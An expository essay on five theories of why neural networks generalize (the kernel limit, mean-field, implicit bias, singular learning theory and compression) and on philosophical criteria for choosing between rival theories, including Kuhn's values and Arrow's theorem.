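# Criteria for judging rival theories of neural network learning

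## Five accounts of how neural networks learn

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. These networks recognise images and translate or write text, and the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters. Engineers have learned to build and train them mostly by trial and error. They know much less about why a trained network also does well on examples outside its training data, and researchers have proposed several theories to explain this.

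Five theories of neural network learning recur in the literature: the kernel limit, the mean-field limit, implicit bias, singular learning theory and the compression account. Philosophers of science have long discussed standards for choosing between rival theories, such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and success with new predictions. The same standards apply here, but they are hard to apply to a theory whose subject and assumptions are unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes deep learning theory as a family of "partially overlapping explanatory programs", each with its own modelling assumptions.

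### Training, test error and the random-label experiment

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a training run: an architecture, a dataset, a loss and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the network f(x; θ), which takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters. The network contains layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

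The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers in the dataset, for example by adding up squared differences. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step the computer finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates its direction from a few randomly chosen examples at a time.

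A low loss on the training examples is a means to low error on new examples from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this error on new examples the true risk in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Nobody can compute it because the source of the data is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the test error, which they measure on examples set aside from training. A network generalizes when it performs well on data not used in training, and the generalization gap is the difference between training error and true risk.

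Statistical learning theory is the classical theory of the gap between a network's performance on its training examples and on new ones. (It shares the abbreviation SLT with singular learning theory, a different body of work.) It bounds the gap using the model class, which is the set of all functions the network could compute under some setting of its parameters. If the class is small, a function from it that fits many examples will probably do about as well on new ones, but if the class is rich enough to fit any data, a good fit is no evidence that the function will do well on new examples.

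Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this reasoning under pressure with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, which leaves no connection between image and label for a network to learn. Then they trained standard networks with the same settings as before. Two were image-recognition designs, Inception and AlexNet, scaled down for small pictures, and the others were plain fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off:

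| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The two Inception runs have the same architecture, parameter count, training procedure and images. Training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by 14 percentage points in one run and by 90 in the other, where test accuracy is no better than the 10% expected from guessing. None of the shared factors can account for this difference, and neither can the size of the model class, which is also the same in both runs.

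According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the random-label experiment shows that the classical theory can't be defended by counting only the part of the model class that gradient descent reaches. If that part were small, the gap between training and test error would also have to be small, so the networks' failure on random labels would have shown up as high training error. Instead, training error was zero. The classical theorems remain true, but they require a model class of limited richness, and these networks don't meet that condition.

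The usual safeguards against overfitting do not explain the networks' accuracy on new data either. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to only 89.05%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data exactly, noise included, which is known as interpolation. Their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so they were learning from the remaining signal and memorising the rest. Test error can also fall again as networks grow beyond the size needed for interpolation, a pattern known as double descent.

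An explanation of generalization has to involve something that differs between the two runs, such as the labels, the function the network learns, or the place in parameter space where training stops.

### The kernel limit

The kernel limit is about networks so wide that training hardly moves any single parameter. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that such a network changes during training in a way that a single fixed function of pairs of inputs controls. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, then worked out the same limit in terms of the parameters. If these stay close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion can stand in for the network:

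f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the output at x changes with each parameter at θ₀. The expansion is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input.

Suppose the network's output on a training example x′ is too high by an amount e. With a squared loss, one step of gradient descent on that example changes the parameters by −η e ∇f(x′; θ₀). Inserting this change into the expansion gives the effect on the output at any other input x, which moves by −η e K(x, x′), where

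K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs as the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs. A correction at one example changes the network's output at another input in proportion to their similarity.

Because the kernel stays fixed, training with the squared loss has an exact solution. The vector of training errors at time t is e^(−ηKt) times the vector of initial errors, where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training examples, and the error along it decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the network fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If the initial output is zero, the prediction at a new input x after long training is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, where X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels.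 This is the formula for kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning.

The theorems of Jacot and colleagues cover fully connected networks with random Gaussian initial parameters and a smooth nonlinearity. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a limit that stays fixed throughout training. This limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters, so the labels do not affect it. Lee and colleagues add that the learning rate must stay below a threshold for the network to follow its linear approximation.

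In the kernel limit, real and random labels therefore differ in how well they align with a kernel fixed before training. A very wide network generalizes when the pattern in the labels lies mostly along the kernel's directions with large eigenvalues. Random labels spread over all directions, so fitting them doesn't help the network predict labels for new inputs.

### The mean-field limit and the lazy/rich distinction

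A kernel that never changes means that the hidden layers never adapt to the task. The mean-field limit also takes the width to infinity, with a smaller output scale, and it keeps the adaptation. Its object is the population of neurons as a whole. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and wrote the output as an average over them:

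f(x) = (1/m) Σ σ(x; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ collects the parameters of neuron i, and σ(x; θᵢ) is that neuron's contribution. Swapping two neurons changes nothing, so the output depends only on how the neurons are distributed over their possible parameter values. For large m, a probability density ρ describes that distribution, and training becomes an equation for the movement of the density:

∂ρ/∂t = 2ξ(t) ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

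The factor ξ(t) comes from the learning rate. V(θ) is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the labels, and U(θ, θ′) is high for two neurons that respond alike. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, towards useful responses and away from those that other neurons already provide, and Ψ changes shape as the neurons move. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. Like particles, neurons cannot jump, so training can get stuck even though the loss is convex as a function of the density and has no bad local minima.

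How far each neuron must move during training depends on the factor α that multiplies the sum over the network's m neurons. If every neuron's parameters move by a distance Δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly mαΔ. Changing the output by a fixed amount therefore requires each neuron to move about 1/(mα). With α = 1/√m, which leads to the kernel limit, that distance is about 1/√m and shrinks toward zero as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the averaging used in mean-field networks, the distance stays the same at any width, so each neuron has to change substantially even in a very wide network.

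Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term lazy training for the case where the parameters barely move. They define training as lazy when the network and its linear approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. Width is one way to make training lazy, and they proved that multiplying the output by a large enough constant does the same for nearly any model whose output starts near zero. The opposite case, in which the internal representations change substantially, is called feature learning or the rich regime.

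Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate a smaller network of three. With a small output multiplier (0.1), the weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a large one (30), the loss falls while the weights hardly move.

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad family of ways to scale the initial weights and the learning rate with width. They proved that every scaling in the family that keeps training stable and lets the network's output change gives exactly one of two limits. In a feature-learning limit, the last hidden layer's response to an input changes during training. In a kernel limit, a fixed kernel determines how the network's output changes. The default settings of common software give a kernel limit once the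 learning rate shrinks enough with width to keep training stable, although finite networks with those settings do learn features.

The derivation by Mei and colleagues assumes a single hidden layer, very many neurons, small training steps and a single pass through the data, which is less realistic for small datasets. The single pass matters for the random-label experiment because a network trained on each example only once has no opportunity to memorise it, so the basic theory does not describe interpolation. The theory does offer a reason why surplus neurons do no harm. Training moves a whole population of neurons towards features that serve the task, and adding more neurons describes the same population in finer detail.

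The term "mean-field" is also often used for a theory of how signals pass through networks at initialization, when the weights are random, and of how large those weights must be for the signal to pass from layer to layer without fading or exploding. This theory uses weights that shrink as 1/√width, as in the kernel limit, and has no equation for learning.

### Implicit bias

A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways, and these solutions give different outputs on new inputs. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without an explicit penalty. Implicit-bias accounts describe which solution a training procedure reaches. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression, the central case.

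Take n examples with d features each, where d is larger than n, and look for weights w with Xw = y. The rows of the matrix X are the examples and y holds the labels. Start gradient descent from w = 0. Every update adds a multiple of some example to w, so w always remains a combination of the examples, w = Xᵀa for some list of coefficients a. If training fits the data exactly, then XXᵀa = y, and when the examples are linearly independent this equation has a single solution. Gradient descent must therefore end at

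w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This solution is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit equals w + v, where Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every example and hence to w, so by Pythagoras w + v is longer than w.

A case with one example and two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose fitting the example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every point on a line satisfies this condition, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent starting from zero can move only along the example's direction, (1, 2), so it stops at the point (1, 2). This solution has the smallest norm, although the loss contains no penalty on large weights.

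The derivation requires a model that is linear in its parameters, parameters that start at zero, and training that continues until the fit is exact. If the parameters start elsewhere, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to the starting point. In nonlinear models, the bias depends on how the parameters enter the function and on their initial size. Yang and Hu recall a toy model in which a large initialization leads to solutions with a small sum of squares, as in the linear case, while a small initialization leads to solutions with a small sum of absolute values, which tend to have many zero entries. No general formula identifies the quantity that training keeps small in the networks used in practice.

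On this account of the random-label puzzle, a network generalizes because gradient descent finds, among all the exact fits, one that is small in some suitable sense. The account also assumes that with real labels this small solution captures the true pattern. The proof doesn't establish this, since it shows that the weights are small but doesn't cover new data.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the function unchanged. The theory is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution over parameters and describes the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how probable each setting makes the data.

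Its central quantity is the free energy F, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data when one averages over the prior. Lower is better. For n examples,

F ≈ n × loss + λ log n

where the loss is the average loss per example at the best parameters and λ is the learning coefficient. This number measures how quickly good parameters run out as the standard rises. Take the volume of all settings whose loss lies within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. With n examples, the data can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so the settings that remain plausible fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. A small λ means that a large volume of settings does nearly as well as the best one.

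In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models. Redundancy lowers λ. For example, suppose the function f(x) = abx has parameters a and b, and the true slope is 3. Every pair with ab = 3 fits perfectly, and the pairs that fit nearly perfectly form a thin strip along that curve, whose width shrinks like √ε. So λ is ½, whereas half the number of parameters is 1.

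The same formula applies separately to each region of parameter space, with a local learning coefficient, λ, that measures the model's effective complexity near a given setting. A region's free energy therefore depends on both its fit and its complexity. If one region has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 30, the first has the lower free energy until the data reach about 20,000 examples. Beyond that, the second region's better fit outweighs its higher λ, and the posterior shifts to it.

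The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, that the loss is a sufficiently regular function of the parameters, and that the prior gives weight to the best settings. It is also asymptotic, with n going to infinity while the network stays fixed, whereas the small Inception network had 33 parameters for every training image. The formula describes the posterior, so applying it to an ordinary network also requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent ends up roughly where the posterior puts its weight. If all this holds, networks generalize because real labels can be fitted well with a λ far below half the parameter count, and the expected excess error on new data is about λ/n. Fitting random labels requires a region of much higher λ.

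### The compression account

The compression account holds that networks generalize because what they learn has a short description. Its object is a message. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the images. The sender may list the labels one by one, or first describe a model that predicts them and then list only the corrections. The length of the second kind of message is the two-part code:

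total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second term is the sum of −log₂ p over all examples, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model with the smallest total.

In CIFAR-10, a random label out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, and no code can do better on average. For the true labels, a model that gives probability 0.99 to each correct answer reduces the second term to about 725 bits. But the total also includes the model's description. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes nearly 53 million bits, over 300 times as many as the plain list of labels. The account therefore depends on a much shorter description of the trained network, for example one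 with coarsely rounded weights or with most of them removed.

A counting argument connects short descriptions with generalization. At most 2ᵏ models have a description of k bits. A model with true error p labels n independent examples all correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that at least one k-bit model with error p or higher labels them all correctly is therefore at most 2ᵏ e^(−pn). If a network with a 10,000-bit description fitted all 50,000 labels, one could conclude with 99% confidence that its error on new images is at most about 14%. With a description of 166,000 bits or more, the bound on the error exceeds 100% and gives no information.

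The argument requires fixing the code and the length k before looking at the data. Otherwise one could assign the shortest codeword to whichever model happened to fit. No single code is the correct one, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a hypothesis with a short description under one encoding can have a long description under another. They also attribute the strength of classical guarantees to the size of the class. Few models have short descriptions, so it is improbable that one of them fits by luck. The account also assumes that training finds a compressible solution when one exists, which the counting argument does not address. Under these assumptions, a network generalizes when its description is much shorter than the list of labels it reproduces, and no such description exists for random labels.

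## What makes one scientific theory better than another

The five accounts of neural network learning rest on different assumptions, so comparing them requires standards that do not come from any one of them. Most later discussions of theory choice start from the list of criteria in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn had argued earlier that no proof can settle the choice between an established theory and a new one, which critics took to mean that scientists choose by mob psychology. He replied that scientists share good reasons for their choices, although these reasons leave room for disagreement.

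### Kuhn's five values

A theory is accurate when its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations in its domain. Kuhn counts qualitative as well as quantitative agreement. A theory is consistent when it contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related matters. It has broad scope when its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was designed to explain. It is simple when it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused, which is close to what other philosophers call unification. It is fruitful when it leads researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

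Scientists who accept all five values can still choose differently, because each value is imprecise and the values can conflict. Kuhn illustrated both problems with the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which puts the sun there. Copernicus's system was no simpler for a working astronomer, because predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system. But it was simpler in another sense, because it needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of a planet's motion, such as its occasional backward drift across the sky, while Ptolemy's needed two.

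Ptolemy's system was more consistent than Copernicus's with the accepted physics of the time, which required a stationary earth and also explained falling stones and water pumps. Neither system was more accurate until Kepler drastically revised the Copernican one, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. An astronomer in 1550 who cared most about consistency and one who cared most about the number of circles would have disagreed without either making a mistake.

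Each of two rival theories can also do better than the other on the same value, because they explain different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weight changes that chemists measured in reactions, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to explain. The phlogiston theory held that burning materials give off a substance, and it explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more. Neural network theorists face a similar choice between the kernel limit, which gives exact formulas, and the mean-field limit, which accounts for feature learning.

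Some philosophers object to calling these criteria "values." *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* argues that the word suggests scientists choose their criteria freely, since two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong. The objection is most convincing for accuracy, because scientists aren't free to decide that agreement with experiment doesn't count. It is weaker for the balance between scope and simplicity, because Kuhn's historical cases show competent scientists disagreeing about it.

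### Longino's list and Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher of science Helen Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that a theory's content goes beyond the observations that can test it, so no amount of data singles out one theory. To deal with this problem, called underdetermination, philosophers have often added criteria such as simplicity or generality. Longino questions the status of these criteria.

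In 1994 Helen Longino published a list of criteria as an alternative to Kuhn's, which Stegenga (2015) summarises in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. Her criteria are novelty, ontological heterogeneity (admitting several kinds of things instead of reducing them to one), mutuality of interaction (treating influence as running in both directions), applicability to human needs, and accessibility of ideas. Two of these conflict with Kuhn's values. Novelty favours a break with accepted theories, whereas consistency favours agreement with them, and heterogeneity can count against the theory with the fewest ingredients. For example, the kernel limit's link to kernel regression is a merit under consistency but not under novelty.

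Kuhn's and Longino's criteria assess a theory at one moment. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed assessing research programmes, which are series of theories developed over time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. They can always adjust the belt because a failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false. This is known as Duhem's problem.

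Lakatos judged a research programme by what changes to it achieve. A programme is progressive when its successive versions predict new facts and at least some of those predictions turn out to be correct. It is degenerating when its supporters only patch it to fit results that others have already found. In Newton's programme, for instance, Edmond Halley used the laws of motion and gravitation to calculate when a comet would return, and it reappeared in 1758, as he had predicted.

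Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes also applies to theories of neural networks. Suppose that a network's internal features change more than the kernel limit allows, and a theorist adds a correction for finite width. The correction is progressive if it also predicts something new, such as the rate at which some error shrinks as networks widen, and measurements confirm the prediction. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the network that prompted it. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact must be unknown beforehand to count as new. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his distinction doesn't settle when a scientist must abandon one.

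### A majority cycle and Arrow's theorem

If several criteria matter, the obvious procedure is to rank the theories on each and then combine the rankings. This can fail even when everyone agrees on the criteria and on every ranking. Take three theories, A, B and C, and three criteria:

| Place | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
| 3rd | C | A | B |

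Suppose one theory is better than another overall when it is better on most criteria. A beats B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Each theory loses to another by two criteria to one, so none is best. Comparing two theories and then comparing the winner with the third would select one, but the result would depend on the order. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A.

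Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, showed that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, which gives the problem the same form as one that the economist Kenneth Arrow studied in 1951, how to combine the preferences of individuals into a single ranking for society. Arrow set four conditions on any method of combination. Carried over to theories, they are:

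- Unrestricted domain: the method produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and a third theory makes no difference.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is so powerful that being better on it always makes a theory better overall.

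Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Awarding points for places, for example, avoids the cycle but violates independence. With two points for first place and one for second, A, B and C each score three. If C drops from second to last on scope, A rises to second there and now has four points to B's three. The change in C's position has broken the tie between A and B, even though A and B are in the same order as before on every criterion.

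Kuhn thought that scientists could combine the five values in many defensible ways and had no neutral means of picking one. Okasha's conclusion is more worrying, because it implies that no way of combining them is defensible if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for judging theories.

### Replies to Okasha

Okasha considered ways around the theorem. It does not apply when there are only two theories, and majority rule then meets all four conditions, but scientists often have more than two to choose from, as they do with neural networks. An empiricist might drop non-dictatorship and let accuracy decide, with the other criteria as tie-breakers. Okasha objects that data contain noise, so the theory that fits existing observations most closely often fits their errors too.

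Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejected the unrestricted domain, the assumption that a method of choosing between theories must handle every possible combination of rankings. Experimental results can change which theory fits best but not which is simpler, so the method never faces a case in which the simplicity ranking is reversed. Morreau built a model with seven theories, ranked on fit to data and simplicity. An unrestricted domain would contain more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model, because the simplicity ranking is fixed and there are only 511 possible sets of data.

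In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) replied that this criticism was good but did not remove the threat, because Arrow-style results also hold for many smaller domains. It was still unknown whether, in general, any method could meet the remaining conditions when there are two criteria and one is fixed. For the special case without ties, the economist John Weymark had shown that such a method exists, but that among any three theories, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair. Morreau also found that other versions of the theorem still limit choice in his model.

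Okasha's preferred way out uses more information than rankings contain, an idea he took from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking shows that A is more accurate than B and leaves out by how much. Suppose that scientists could score the three theories, with zero meaning a complete absence of the quality:

| Theory | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
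| B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |

The scores give the same rankings as before, but multiplying them puts C first, B second and A third, with no cycle. Changing the units doesn't affect this order, since doubling every accuracy score doubles every product. This rule meets Arrow's conditions for positive scores. So does a rule that multiplies each product by the accuracy score again, but it gives A 512, B 450 and C 480, so A wins. As Okasha recognised, richer information avoids Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's, in which many methods are acceptable and they favour different theories.

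Stegenga doubts that most sciences have numerical scores for criteria such as simplicity. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s were choosing between the theories that genes consist of protein and that they consist of DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha's main example of a rule with enough information to avoid Arrow's problem is the Bayesian one, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. Stegenga replies that if simplicity and scope help to fix the prior, they must first be combined into one number, which raises Arrow's problem again. Stegenga also points out that theory choice has no equivalent of an election's list of voters. Philosophers disagree about which criteria to include, and an ambiguous criterion such as simplicity splits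 into several.

Grading theories takes less information than scoring them. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion from a common scale, such as excellent, very good, good, fair and poor. Infinitely many methods then meet a set of requirements similar to Arrow's. He recommends comparing the theories' median grades and, if those tie, the grades around them. In his example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity, and grades Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good. Both medians are good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie because its grades lie closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins.

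This is progress on the impossibility, but the weight given to each criterion still decides the outcome. These weights also matter when judging theories of neural network learning, where researchers can measure the gap between predicted and observed test error but have no unit for fruitfulness. A verdict on the five accounts is informative only if it includes the weights used to reach it.

### The standards of deep learning theorists

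Some theorists of deep learning have written down standards of their own. Simon and colleagues want a theory that they call learning mechanics, on the model of mechanics in physics, and list seven things it should be:

| Standard | What it demands | Nearest earlier criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Derivation from a first-principles description of training | None |
| Mathematical | Unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks | Accuracy, in a stricter form |
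| Predictive | Claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | Accuracy |
| Comprehensive | One picture of the training process, hidden representations and final weights | Scope |
| Intuitive | Simple insight in preference to technical complexity | Simplicity |
| Useful | A scientific foundation for engineering | Longino's applicability to human needs |
| Humble | Explicit statements of where the theory fails | None |

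The paper's criteria match Kuhn's only loosely. Kuhn's scope means reaching beyond what a theory was designed to explain, so a theory designed from the start to cover training, representations and weights could be comprehensive without having scope in his sense. The paper's usefulness criterion concerns benefits such as less trial and error in choosing hyperparameters, which are settings like the learning rate that engineers fix before training, while Kuhn's fruitfulness concerns new findings, whether or not anybody can use them. The paper's definition of "predictive" does not require a prediction to come before the measurement, so it leaves open whether explaining a known result counts for less than predicting a new one.

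Humility has no direct counterpart on Kuhn's list, although he did ask for accuracy only within a theory's domain. It matters a great deal for neural networks because all five accounts rely on conditions that ordinary networks do not fully meet, such as infinite width or unlimited data. A theorist who states these conditions shows others where to test the theory. Humility can also make a theory seem narrower in scope, which Simon and colleagues accept. They expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or specially constructed cases.

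The seven criteria do not include consistency with neighbouring theories. The omission is understandable in a young field with few accepted theories, but it means the list gives no reason to prefer an account of neural networks that agrees with established statistics.

If a theory should start from first principles, some of the five accounts have an advantage before anyone compares them with experiments. The kernel limit, the mean-field limit and implicit bias all start from the equation for gradient descent and derive what happens to the network. Singular learning theory starts from a Bayesian posterior, and its link to gradient descent has to be assumed. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions for now, provided that somebody eventually explains them from first principles. The compression account does worst by this criterion, because its counting argument applies to any short description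 that fits the data, however the computer found it. Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. The compression account's main result is a worst-case guarantee, an upper limit on the error that may be far above the network's actual error.

There is a good argument for preferring theories that start from the known equations of training. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers already have these equations and can record every weight and gradient as a network trains, so a theory that starts elsewhere ignores the kind of facts that other sciences have to work hard to discover. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise notes that mathematics and code fully specify a neural network, and that the resulting system is hard to predict because it is complex.

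Knowing the equations that govern training does not make them the best starting point for every question. Simon and colleagues themselves count simple empirical laws as evidence that a theory is emerging, and compare them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle. Kepler published his laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619, and they were accurate for decades before Newton derived them from his mechanics in 1687. Similarly, a theory of neural networks that predicted test error correctly without deriving it from gradient descent would do well on accuracy but fail the demand for first principles.

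## Whether the theories contradict one another or describe different things

Criteria such as accuracy and scope help scientists choose between theories that compete. Theories that answer different questions do not compete, and a scientist can accept both. Two theories are rivals when they meet three conditions:

- The same thing to be explained: both theories answer the same question, such as what output a trained network gives for a new input.
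- The same regime: the assumptions of both theories hold, at least approximately, for the same network, data and training procedure.
- Incompatible consequences: the theories give different answers for at least one quantity that somebody could measure.

A formula for training speed does not contradict a formula for test error, because they describe different quantities. Formulas for very wide and very narrow networks don't contradict each other either, even if all their predicted values differ, because they apply to different networks.

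Much of the literature on the five accounts consists of theorems, and two correct theorems cannot contradict each other. Conflict begins when somebody claims that the conditions of a theorem hold, at least roughly, for a particular network. Zhao notes that the same empirical phenomenon may admit several incompatible idealizations, so each can be sound mathematics while at most one fits the case. Applied to five pairs of theories, the conditions give these results:

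| Pair | Same thing to be explained? | Same regime? | Incompatible consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit and mean-field limit | Yes: how training changes the network | No: they need different output scales | Yes, if applied to one network |
| Kernel limit and implicit bias | Yes: which exact fit training reaches | Yes, for lazy training | No |
| Implicit bias and compression | No: how training picks a solution, and why a solution generalizes | Can overlap | None known |
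| Compression and singular learning theory | Yes: the complexity of a trained network | Can overlap | No, for a suitable code |
| Singular learning theory and kernel limit | Yes: the outputs after training | No: many examples, and very wide networks | Yes, if the posterior stands in for gradient descent |

### A model that moves between the kernel and sparse solutions

The kernel limit and its feature-learning alternatives meet in a model that is simple enough to solve exactly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, which computes

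f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The output is linear in the input, as in ordinary regression, but training adjusts the weights u and v instead of adjusting β directly. Every weight starts at the same value α, the initialization scale, so every βᵢ starts at zero.

Woodworth and colleagues analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because the weights enter as squares, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, and the weights grow or shrink exponentially. At any time uᵢ = α e^(sᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α e^(−sᵢ/2), where the exponents s are a weighted sum of the training examples. Subtracting the squares gives

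βᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ)

The function sinh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2 is close to s when s is small and grows exponentially when s is large.

Suppose that the only training example is x = (1, 2), with label 2. An exact fit requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, and s₂ is always twice s₁ because the second feature is twice the first. If α is large, tiny exponents are enough to fit the example. The function sinh is then almost linear, so β₂ is twice β₁, and the fit is (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, the exponents have to be large, and β₂ becomes many times larger than β₁. Solving the equations for four values of α gives:

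| α | β₁ | β₂ | Growth of u₂ in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.002 times |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 9.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 100 times |

The solution approaches (0, 1) as α shrinks to zero. Among all exact fits, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, and so the smallest L2 norm, while (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values, or L1 norm. For the new input (1, 0) the output is β₁, which is 0.4 in the large-α limit and 0 in the small-α limit. The large-α run is lazy training because the weight u₂ hardly moves, whereas at small α it grows by orders of magnitude.

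For every α in between, Woodworth and colleagues proved that gradient flow, if it fits the data exactly, ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so at large α minimising Q means minimising the sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, and as α goes to zero, minimising Q leads to the smallest sum of absolute values.

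The choice between the L1 and L2 solutions matters a great deal when only a few of many features are relevant. If r of d features affect the label, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, that is about 35 examples versus 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A better kernel would not remove this difference in general, because the L1 norm is not the norm of any kernel.

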